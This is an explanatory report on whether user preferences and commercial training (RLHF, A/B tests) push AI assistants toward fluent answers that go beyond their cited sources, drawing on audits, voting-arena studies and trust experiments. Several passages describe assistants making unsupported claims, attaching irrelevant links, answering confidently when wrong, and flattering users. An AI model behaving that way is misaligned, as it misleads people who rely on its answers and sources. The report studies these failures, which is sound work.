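# Market and user-preference pressure against grounded AI answers

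## What is a grounded answer, and how could a market select against it?

AI assistants such as Perplexity, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions in prose, and most can search the web first and link to the pages they used. An answer is grounded, or source-faithful, when the pages it cites or the documents the user supplied support its factual claims. An assistant can also go beyond its sources and give an answer that sounds more complete or certain than the evidence justifies.

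Some readers may prefer that second kind of answer. If many do, and if companies train and sell assistants based on what readers like, competition could work against grounded answers even if no one intends to mislead. This would affect many people. Google now places AI Overviews, short summaries from its Gemini model, above its ordinary search results, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of AI Overviews users at 2.5 billion a month.

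### An example

Suppose that an assistant has a single source, an invented summary of a medical trial:

> In a 12-week trial, 80 adults with mild insomnia took either a herbal extract or a placebo. Those who took the extract fell asleep nine minutes sooner on average. The trial did not measure how long they slept.

A user asks whether the extract helps with sleep. A grounded answer might read:

> In one 12-week trial of 80 adults with mild insomnia, people who took the extract fell asleep about nine minutes sooner than people who took a placebo. The trial did not measure how long they slept.

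A smoother answer might read:

> In a trial of adults with mild insomnia, the extract helped people fall asleep faster. They also slept longer and woke up more rested. Most people notice the difference within two weeks. The extract is safe to take every night.

The smoother answer would be more useful to someone deciding whether to buy the extract if the assistant had any basis for it, but only its opening sentence comes from the source.

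Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used two measures for this kind of failure, in an audit where only about half of the sentences had full support. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Say that the smoother answer has links on its first three sentences:

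| Statement | Link to the source? | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The extract helped people fall asleep faster | Yes | Yes |
| They slept longer and woke up more rested | Yes | No |
| Most people notice the difference within two weeks | Yes | No |
| The extract is safe to take every night | No | No |

One of the three citations supports its statement, so precision is 33%. One of the four statements has full support, so recall is 25%. The grounded answer, with a link on each of its two sentences, scores 100% on both. Auditors need both numbers because either one alone can mislead. If the assistant dropped its two bad links and changed nothing else, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 25% and the reader would be no better informed.

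### Truth, confidence and flattery

Groundedness is not the same as truth. The extract in the example may well be safe to take every night, in which case the smoother answer makes a true claim without support. A supported claim can also be false. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, includes an answer Microsoft's Copilot gave when a BBC journalist asked whether to worry about bird flu. Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and linked to a BBC article from 2006, which supported the claim but was almost twenty years out of date.

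Groundedness also differs from calibration. An assistant is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it marks as 80% certain are correct. It could be calibrated while answering from memory, without sources. It could also be grounded but overconfident, for example if it repeated the finding of one small, weak study in the study's own unhedged wording.

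Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, by agreement or flattery, at the expense of accuracy. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) put the same contested claims to assistants, both as a fact-checker who wanted to verify a claim and as a believer who wanted it confirmed. GPT-5's cited sources supported almost the same share of the factual claims in its answers to each, 84.3% for the fact-checker and 84.8% for the believer. Similar groundedness doesn't rule out sycophancy, because an assistant can please a believer by choosing which well-sourced facts to mention.

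These distinctions matter because much of the research on what users like concerns flattery or confidence, and evidence that people enjoy agreement does not by itself show that they prefer unsupported claims.

### How grounded are current assistants?

Two teams audited Google's AI Overviews in 2026 and got very different figures. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April, broke the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compared each claim with the pages cited for it. About 11% lacked support. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% and did not address another 7.0%, although the researchers' software may have failed to retrieve text that supported some of those.

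Agnoli and colleagues put health questions to Google in September and got much worse results. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation, and that 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, advice that none of the cited pages contained.

These results do not show that AI Overviews deteriorated over the summer. The health questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI compiled for testing models, and averaged 44 words, much longer than a typical search. The units also differ. A long statement can fail because one part lacks support, whereas splitting it into separate claims lets the supported parts count. Software assessed the support, and when Agnoli and colleagues checked 100 of its assessments by hand, they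 disagreed with 19. In 16 of those, they found support that the software had missed. Their 56.7% figure allows for such errors.

More worryingly, 17.6% of the overviews in the health audit that answered high-risk questions, such as those about possible emergencies, cited no sources, compared with 6.4% of those that answered low-risk questions.

Chat assistants fall between the two audits. In the second half of 2025, Vykopal and colleagues tested four of them, with web search switched on, on 100 claims from fact-checking articles. The cited sources supported 86% of factual claims from Perplexity, 85% from GPT-5, 83% from GPT-4o and 74% from Alibaba's Qwen Chat. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers checked passages without their own citation against every source in the conversation, and fact-checkers had already written about the topics. Results vary similarly for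 deep research agents, which browse at length and then write long reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality.

The BBC and EBU study used human raters instead of software. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in May and June 2025. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, since 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The sourcing category is broader than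 groundedness because it also covers answers with no sources. The raters also had a stake in the results, because they had asked the assistants to use their own organisations' reporting where possible. Still, such a wide gap between products suggests that poor sourcing was not simply due to the technical limits of the time.

On the BBC's own questions, the share of AI assistants' answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact on ten weeks of daily tests in 2026, describes many reliable answers but also outdated facts and inconsistent attribution to sources.

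But accuracy and groundedness don't have to improve together. The start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches for the *New York Times*, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. It ran them in October 2025, when Gemini 2 powered AI Overviews, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose to about nine in ten, but the share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The Decoder also reported Google's reply that the study has "serious holes". Agnoli and colleagues, who used a classifier that Oumi makes, found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. If that holds more widely, a company can make its answers right more often without making them easier to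 check, and users who judge an assistant by whether it turned out to be right will not push the company to fix that.

Assistants also decline fewer questions than they used to. In the BBC and EBU study they refused 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's earlier round. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) shows what can happen when an assistant answers regardless. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. An ordinary Google search could trace each excerpt within its first three results. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer.

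Tow Center researchers found that paid AI tools can guess more often than free ones. Perplexity Pro, at $20 a month, and Grok 3, at $40, identified more articles correctly than their free counterparts but also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined to answer less often. Because the task was to identify articles, the finding is evidence more about confidence and citation than about whether sources support claims. It also doesn't show that anyone paid extra for the confidence.

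None of these audits shows why grounding fails. It can fail without any market pressure, because finding the right page is hard, pages change, and models make mistakes. Attributing these failures to market pressure requires examining how companies decide which answers are good.

### How companies make and sell an assistant

A company first trains a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model can write fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant. To improve it, the company collects preference data, either by showing people two answers to the same question and recording which one they liked better or by gathering thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores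 them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score sA and answer B has score sB, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB)))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. Suppose the reward model gives the smooth answer about the herbal extract a score of 1.5 and the grounded one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 73%, of people would pick the smooth answer. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50%.

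The formula doesn't include why people chose as they did. A rater who compared the answer with its source line by line leaves the same kind of record as one who liked the tone, so groundedness affects the score only to the extent that it changed someone's choice. Companies also train on other signals, such as whether code passes its tests, and they can reward an assistant directly for staying within its sources. They largely decide how much weight each signal gets.

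Before releasing a new version to everyone, the company may run an A/B test. It gives the version to randomly chosen users and checks whether they rate answers higher, come back more often or subscribe more than other users do. Such a test can favour a change that the company later regrets. For example, test users liked OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, but OpenAI soon withdrew it for being too flattering.

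The money comes mostly from subscriptions, advertising, and businesses that pay for access to the models. A subscription business needs people to keep finding the product worth its price, while an advertising business needs them to keep visiting. Xu and colleagues observed that Google's sponsored results continue to appear on pages with AI Overviews, sometimes above the overview. Neither subscription nor advertising income depends directly on whether a cited page supports the sentence next to it.

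### The selection argument

Put together, these practices suggest a process a little like natural selection. Companies produce many variants of an assistant, keep those that people respond to and discard the rest. The argument that this works against grounded answers has four premises:

1. People prefer persuasive answers, meaning answers that readers tend to believe or rate highly, even when those answers are less grounded than the alternative.
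2. People rarely detect or check what is ungrounded.
3. Companies optimise their assistants for that preference.
4. No other force, such as lost customers, professional buyers or legal liability, corrects the result.

If all four premises hold, assistants will be less grounded than companies could have made them. Grounding could still improve every year, with better technology raising it while market pressure kept it below the level it would otherwise have reached. Neither the improvement from 51% to 37% in the BBC's results nor the decline that Oumi measured therefore shows whether the argument is right, and one has to test the premises themselves.

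The premise about preference is the easiest to test. Researchers can show people pairs of answers that match in length and style but differ in groundedness, and count how often people choose each kind. If they choose the grounded answer at least as often as the other, this premise is false and the argument fails. The pairs need to match because a preference for longer answers could otherwise look like a preference for unsupported ones.

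Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, a comment piece by Reeves (2026) in the trade publication *Press Gazette*. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. But clicks are a poor measure of checking, because some people click without comparing anything and others spot a dubious claim without clicking. The premise would fail if ordinary readers caught most unsupported claims in normal use. It might also fail if only a few did, provided they complained loudly enough for companies and other users to hear.

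Strong evidence of what companies optimise would come from whether they release new versions that users like but that do worse on source checks. If companies routinely hold such versions back, or train with penalties for unsupported claims that outweigh the reward for pleasing people, then they are not putting user preference ahead of groundedness. A published groundedness score proves little by itself, since a company can measure groundedness and then ignore the result.

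The last premise is the hardest to specify because many things could act as a corrective. Customers might leave after a wrong answer harms them, a hospital or law firm might require verifiable sources before signing a contract, or a court might award damages for a false answer. Such pressure would refute the premise only if it improved grounding in the assistants that most people use. A carefully sourced product for lawyers would not count if the same company's free assistant did not improve.

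## Do people choose grounded answers over ungrounded ones?

Early evidence that people might not choose grounded answers came from a 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues. They put 1,450 questions to each of four assistants that searched the web: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The 34 paid raters also recorded, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that each answer was helpful and informative. They gave the highest average rating to the assistant with the least accurate citations, and the lowest to the one with the most accurate.

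| Assistant | Citation precision | Citation recall | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Across the four assistants, the correlation between citation precision and usefulness is -0.96, where -1 is a perfect negative correlation, so assistants with higher citation precision tended to be rated less useful. The raters scored usefulness before checking any citations, so they were in much the same position as a reader who never checks them.

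This correlation is weak evidence for the selection argument because it covers only four assistants. Their average ratings differ by only 0.28 points, and the result depends on how groundedness is measured. With citation recall instead of precision, the correlation calculated from the table is only about -0.53, and it is due entirely to YouChat, which often gave no citations. Among the other three assistants, higher recall went with higher ratings.

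Usefulness and precision were also both higher for Google searches that Wikipedia could answer than for questions from other collections, which included exam essays and debate topics. A question with a clear published answer is probably easier to answer well and to source well.

### Sticking too closely to a source

Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains their result. An assistant that copies or closely paraphrases a web page will usually have accurate citations, but the page may not answer the question. For example, when they asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated statements about biological evolution from two web pages and cited both correctly. The assistants whose wording stayed closest to their sources also tended to have the highest precision, with a correlation of 0.80, though again across only four assistants.

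If this explanation is right, the raters marked answers down for being irrelevant, and an assistant could avoid the problem without inventing anything. It could look for a better page or say that it had not found one.

A study of maths tutoring from the same year found a similar pattern. In *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each of 51 real questions from an online forum for school students under three instructions. The first gave the model no source. The second supplied a textbook section and told the model to use it only if it was relevant. The third told the model to reference the section in its answer. Nine educators and designers of educational technology then ranked the answers.

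The educators preferred the answers written with optional use of the textbook. The answers with compulsory use did no better than those written without the book. The educators evidently had some reason for their preference other than a liking for moderate grounding. They did not consider the winning answers significantly more grounded than the ones written without the book, and a winning answer's rank did not depend on how grounded they thought it was.

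The researchers judged the textbook section that their software picked to be at least partly relevant for only a third of the questions. They found no significant relationship between relevance and the rankings, even though a model that has to use an irrelevant page will write a worse answer. They also did not ask any students, who might have ranked the answers differently. Groundedness in one textbook also matters less in maths than in news or medicine, because a correct explanation of how to multiply fractions is just as good if it comes from somewhere else.

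### Voters reward links, relevant or not

Much more data comes from people who chose between answers to their own questions. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) set up a website where anyone could put a question to two anonymous search assistants and vote for the better answer. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025 they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, covering 13 models. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries. They asked for a simple fact in only 19.3% of their questions, and for things like recommendations, explanations or analysis in the rest.

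To see what voters rewarded, the researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each feature has a coefficient, which is positive if answers with more of that feature tended to win. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations.

They then looked at whether the quality of the citations mattered. For about 800 conversations, they downloaded the cited pages and had a Gemini model judge whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of about 0.29, and irrelevant citations had one of about 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

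Suppose two answers from equally strong models differ by one unit in supporting citations and are otherwise alike. With these coefficients, the formula predicts that the answer with more supporting citations wins about 57% of the votes (1/(1 + exp(-0.29))). A one-unit lead in irrelevant citations also gives a win rate of about 57% (1/(1 + exp(-0.27))). A unit is a step on a normalised scale of the difference between two answers, not one extra link.

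Voters seem to have given an answer about as much credit for an irrelevant link as for a good one, though they did not penalize supported claims. This indifference could still hurt grounding, because finding a page that supports a sentence takes much more work than adding a loosely related link, and a company that trained only on such votes would reward both equally.

Miroyan and colleagues describe this analysis as purely correlational. Answers with many links may also be more thorough or accurate, and voters may have preferred them for that reason. Voters did not judge answers by the number of links alone. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cited fewer sources than comparable models without reasoning but generally won more often.

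To establish that links themselves win votes, researchers would have to show people the same answer with different links. Some evidence suggests that links have an effect of their own. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which adding sources to an AI system's answers made people more confident in the conclusions they drew and appeared to make the answers more credible.

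An "irrelevant" label on a citation also doesn't prove that the assistant invented the claim. When the researchers looked at examples, they found fabricated connections, but also pages on related topics and claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the claims in such answers match pages that the assistant found in its search but did not cite. In those cases the voter received a supported claim with the wrong link, which makes the claim harder to check but doesn't suggest that voters like inventions.

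### Search against no search

Miroyan and colleagues also ran two tests of whether people want answers that draw on web sources. The first compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chatbot site, where people do not usually expect a search. They turned off the links in the text so that voters could not be swayed by them. Overall, the votes were nearly even, with 143 for search, 156 against it and 245 ties. When people wanted to look up a fact, however, they preferred the version with search. If people had no real preference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in 80 times (p = 0.012).

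The researchers attribute this to the precise dates, names and figures in the search version's answers. That is plausible, but the difference in precision was not statistically significant in the samples they compared.

In the second test, the version without search faced a range of search assistants on Search Arena. It lost by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties, and did worst on factual questions. On requests to pull information together, the search assistants stated a limitation or caveat in 71.7% of their answers, compared with 52.2% for the version without search. Voters still slightly preferred the search assistants on these requests, so the caveats do not seem to have put them off much.

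In the same data, these tests are the best evidence against the premise that people prefer persuasive answers even when those answers are less grounded. People who want a fact seem to value an answer that draws on a source. But an assistant can search the web and then make claims that go beyond what it found, as the one in the herbal extract example did, so a company could meet the demand for search and still leave many sentences unsupported.

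### Researchers are harder to impress

People who know a subject well may vote differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature, which collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers. The first 102 researchers had each written at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training before voting. Both models in a pair received the same 30 passages from papers, so the voters were comparing how well each model used its sources, not how well it searched.

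The table converts the coefficients from both sites into predicted win rates for an answer that is one unit ahead on a feature.

| Feature of the answer | General users, Miroyan and colleagues | Researchers, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 58% | 54% |
| More citations | 55% | 51% |
| More supporting citations | 57% | 54% |
| More irrelevant citations | 57% | 46%, including contradicting ones |

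Researchers barely responded to the number of citations and marked answers down for bad citations, as one would expect of people who recognise the papers or are willing to look them up. Expertise may not explain the difference, because the two sites also differed in their questions and layout. For example, Zhao and colleagues removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points, which may have left voters with fewer distractions.

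Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the researchers' votes, controlling for length and content. An answer that led its rival by one standard deviation (a measure of how much answers typically differ) in number of citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. An answer with the same lead in variety of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win.

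They found the same two tendencies in a much smaller set of 169 choices by PhD-level annotators, where they could also count mismatches, such as a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list. An answer with one standard deviation more mismatches was 10.1 points less likely to win. Readers can spot such a mismatch without opening a source, so this result shows that they dislike careless referencing, but not necessarily that they notice unsupported claims. Length had a larger effect than any citation measure, at 21.4 points. This analysis is also correlational.

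Votes on scientific writing do not always favor careful citation. *OmniScientist* (2025) discusses votes on literature reviews in which the reviews with more citations consistently scored higher, often beating those that cited a few well-chosen papers. The researchers call this a visual bias, since evaluators seemed to take frequent references as a sign of expertise.

General users matter more to the selection argument because most people who use an assistant are not experts on what they ask about. If a company pooled both groups' votes, the researchers' objections to bad citations would count only in proportion to the number of researchers.

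### Telling people which answer is better supported

Perhaps ordinary readers would choose grounded answers if they knew which ones were grounded. Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested something close to this in *Trust Me on This*. They wrote pairs of answers to 30 questions, deliberately making one answer in each pair better, and asked crowd workers which they trusted more. They then showed the workers the same pair with a truthful explanation of each answer's quality and asked again.

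In two-thirds of the comparisons, the better answer drew on relevant passages and the weaker one came from the model's memory. The explanation listed the passages behind the better answer and said the weaker one had no traceable source. In the remaining third, the weaker answer covered only one aspect of the topic, and the explanation listed what that answer might have missed.

The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. They answered on a five-point scale and could trust both answers equally, so they did not necessarily choose the weaker answer in the other 216 comparisons without explanations. In 69 cases, an explanation moved someone from the weaker answer to the better one. Fifty of those were among the 200 comparisons where the answers differed in sourcing.

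The workers' comments help explain the low starting point. The workers often favoured a weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and specific examples made an answer seem trustworthy whether or not they were accurate. Some saw little use for sources in matters of opinion, including one who wrote, "Sources are not needed for subjective questions."

The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Only 21 people took part, and the six who completed all five sets of questions supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Everyone saw each pair twice, and workers who had just read that one answer has no traceable source could guess which choice the researchers considered right. No comparison group judged the pairs twice without explanations. Also, the question was about trust, and someone might trust one answer more but prefer to use the other.

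Even after reading a plain statement of each answer's strengths and weaknesses, the workers did not choose the better answer in 135 of 300 comparisons. Explanations in a commercial assistant would probably persuade users less often, because to match this effect, its maker would have to tell them just as bluntly that an answer had no source.

### What people say they want

People ask for well-sourced answers when asked to describe their ideal assistant. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had written a few sentences in 2023 about how an AI model should behave. Common themes included giving factual information, citing reputable sources and admitting uncertainty. About two years later, 92% agreed that their statement still represented their preferences, although nearly half edited it when given the chance. The share who used AI models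 every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3% over the same period, so more experience does not seem to have changed what most of them said they wanted. The only theme that became significantly more common was personalised guidance.

The same people then talked to four models without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained two of the models further on ratings that participants and others gave in the original study. One adapted to each person's own ratings, and the other learned from everyone's together. Participants picked the personalised model's opening response as their favourite in 31.8% of trials and the other's in 28.5%, compared with 22.0% for the same model without the extra training. A fourth model, which received a description of the user instead, did worst.

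The extra training had made the models' answers longer, more specific and more sycophantic, and had made the models behave more like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. Participants rewarded all of these traits. Each additional 100 characters in an opening response multiplied the odds that someone would choose it by 1.57. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on each of the other traits, and compared these scores with the participants' ratings out of 100. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for friend-like behaviour.

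The traits in this analysis did not include accuracy or groundedness, so the ratings do not show whether participants would have given up sources for flattery. Someone can want an assistant to be both accurate and pleasant. A company that relied on ratings like these would learn a good deal about how much users like length and agreement, but might learn little about how much they want sources.

Specificity had the largest effect of the three traits, but specific claims can be grounded or ungrounded. In the herbal extract example, the trial supports "about nine minutes sooner" but not "within two weeks", which is just as specific. Readers who reward specific answers will favour the grounded one only if they can tell which one it is.

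## Can people tell when a fluent, confident answer is wrong?

A reader can catch a bad claim by noticing that it sounds wrong or by comparing it with the source. Some problems only show up in the comparison. Someone who knows about sleep remedies might doubt that a herbal extract is safe to take every night, but nobody can tell from the answer alone that the trial it cites never measured how long people slept.

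Most experiments tested whether people believe false answers, not whether they notice unsupported ones. These experiments probably overestimate how well readers catch unsupported claims, because a false claim may conflict with something the reader already knows. Data on clicks are more direct evidence about groundedness.

### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on browsing data shared by 900 US adults. The data included nearly 69,000 Google searches from March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. When an AI summary appeared, people clicked on one of its cited sources in 1% of visits, as Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary.

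Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others, which may explain part of the gap between 8% and 15%. But the randomised experiment on clicks that Xu and colleagues cite suggests that the summaries caused much of the gap.

Readers click so few cited links that they can't be catching most unsupported claims by checking the sources, though clicks are only a rough measure of checking. An overview also tends to cite several pages, so a reader who opens one may miss the page cited for the unsupported claim.

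A few careful readers might be enough to catch an error if many people saw the same answer. At Pew's rate, a million views of one overview would lead to about 10,000 clicks on its sources, and some of those readers might complain. But a chat assistant writes a new answer each time someone asks, so if that person doesn't check it, probably nobody will.

People who skip the sources aren't necessarily careless. If checking always reveals an error, it is worth the trouble when

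p × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c is the cost of checking. If one answer in ten is wrong and checking takes a minute, it pays to check only when an error would cost more than ten minutes. Many everyday questions fall below that. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, describe an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) in which people had to find the best of several options using either Google or ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and did no worse.

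The formula leaves out how one person's checking benefits others. A reader who finds and reports an unsupported claim helps later users and gives the company a reason to improve, but does all the work of checking. Even if each person checks as much as is sensible for them, companies may hear about too few errors.

### Fluent and friendly answers

If people rarely open the sources, they have to judge an answer by its content and style. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands varied whether a chatbot's language was fluent or curt and whether its answers contained hallucinations, or made-up information. Users rated a fluent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's research overview, *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

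The tie suggests that users had some sense that something was wrong, but that good prose made up for it. If fluency raised the ratings and errors had no effect, the eloquent chatbot would have scored higher. A tie makes sense if errors lowered its ratings about as much as eloquence raised them.

For a company, that means better writing could hide the effect of worse content on users' ratings. But a chatbot can both write well and be correct, and if the two effects simply add up, users would rate such a chatbot highest.

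A conversational style can also make misinformation more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran an experiment with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list, and it replied with misinformation in either a more or a less conversational style. People who got the more conversational replies found the information more credible. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University news article, reports that this held even for absurd claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

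Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. People are less likely to apply it when an assistant is chatty. The rule is a poor guide to medical facts, since a machine doesn't need to detect emotions to report what a trial found. But it may make readers more cautious, and they lose that caution when the assistant sounds human.

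Yazan and colleagues randomly gave 199 people a warm or a neutral chatbot to help with factual questions. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mayerhofer and colleagues (2025), in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of these participants considered the chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

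Explanations don't reliably protect people from wrong answers either. In a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues (2024; also described by Yazan and colleagues), people who got help from ChatGPT judged claims as accurately overall as people who read Wikipedia passages, and did so faster. But they became less accurate when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, and its correct explanations made up for this in the overall result.

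### What happens when the advice is almost always wrong

Following an assistant that is usually right is reasonable, so it is hard to distinguish misplaced trust from good sense in an ordinary experiment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) addressed this problem by using an assistant that was nearly always wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, without knowing its name.

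The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that the model would have little information to draw on. In the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, a character called Monica drives a Toyota Aygo. When asked what vehicle she drives, the model said a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflects her practical and resourceful nature.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could ask it declined 3%.

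The other three experiments also tested the effect of financial incentives. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the third and fourth experiments, people chose whether to ask the AI. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically, much as an AI Overview does.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
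|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid groups, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. If the AI had only encouraged people to guess when they would otherwise have declined to answer, those using it would have got at least as many questions right as those without it. Some people must have given the AI's answer in place of a correct one that they knew or would have guessed.

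People with AI were also much more confident in their answers. The third experiment asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 75.9 for people with AI and 29.6 for people without it. Being asked about confidence may have led people to guess, which could explain why fewer of them declined to answer in that experiment than in the others.

Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own view towards an adviser's. That comparison may be a little unfair to their participants. Someone estimating a quantity has a view to defend, but many people have no initial answer to a question such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*.

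The experiments show how wrong advice affects people. They don't show how often AI advice is wrong, because the researchers chose both the questions and the model to produce errors. When they tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about Monica's car wrong but were often right on the others.

With a better assistant, the same habit of following advice would raise accuracy. Suppose that people gave the correct answer 90% of the time when the AI was right, and 9.2% of the time when it was wrong, as in the unpaid groups. If the AI is right on a share r of the questions, people's accuracy would be

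0.90r + 0.092(1 - r)

This exceeds the 27.5% accuracy that people achieved alone once r is above about 23%. On questions this hard, an assistant could be wrong three times out of four and still leave people slightly more accurate, so they would have little reason to stop using it. But if they stopped saying "I don't know", they would pass on the wrong answers with as much confidence as the right ones. Nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the AI is usually right.

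The participants also had no cited sources to open, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere. The results therefore show whether people noticed errors and how confident they felt, but not whether they would check a link.

### Do stakes and experience help?

Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. When paid, they asked the AI about fewer of the six questions, 4.93 instead of 5.44 in the third experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the fourth. In all three experiments with payment, people with AI gave more correct answers when they were paid. The AI's answers were the same in the paid and unpaid groups, so the gain must have come from how people used them.

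Payment had much less effect on whether people admitted they didn't know. In the third experiment, its effect on how often people declined to answer was not statistically significant. In the fourth, where a reminder of the payment accompanied every question, it raised the share of declined answers from 2% to 8% among people with AI, still far below the 32% among unpaid people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would have less effect on people who could use AI than on those who couldn't, but they found no significant difference.

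Under the payment rule, participants gained on average from answering a question only if they were more than 50% likely to be right, and they could avoid any loss by writing "I don't know" for all six questions. In the fourth experiment, paid participants with AI answered 16% of questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, losing about 36 cents on average. Those without AI lost about 3 cents.

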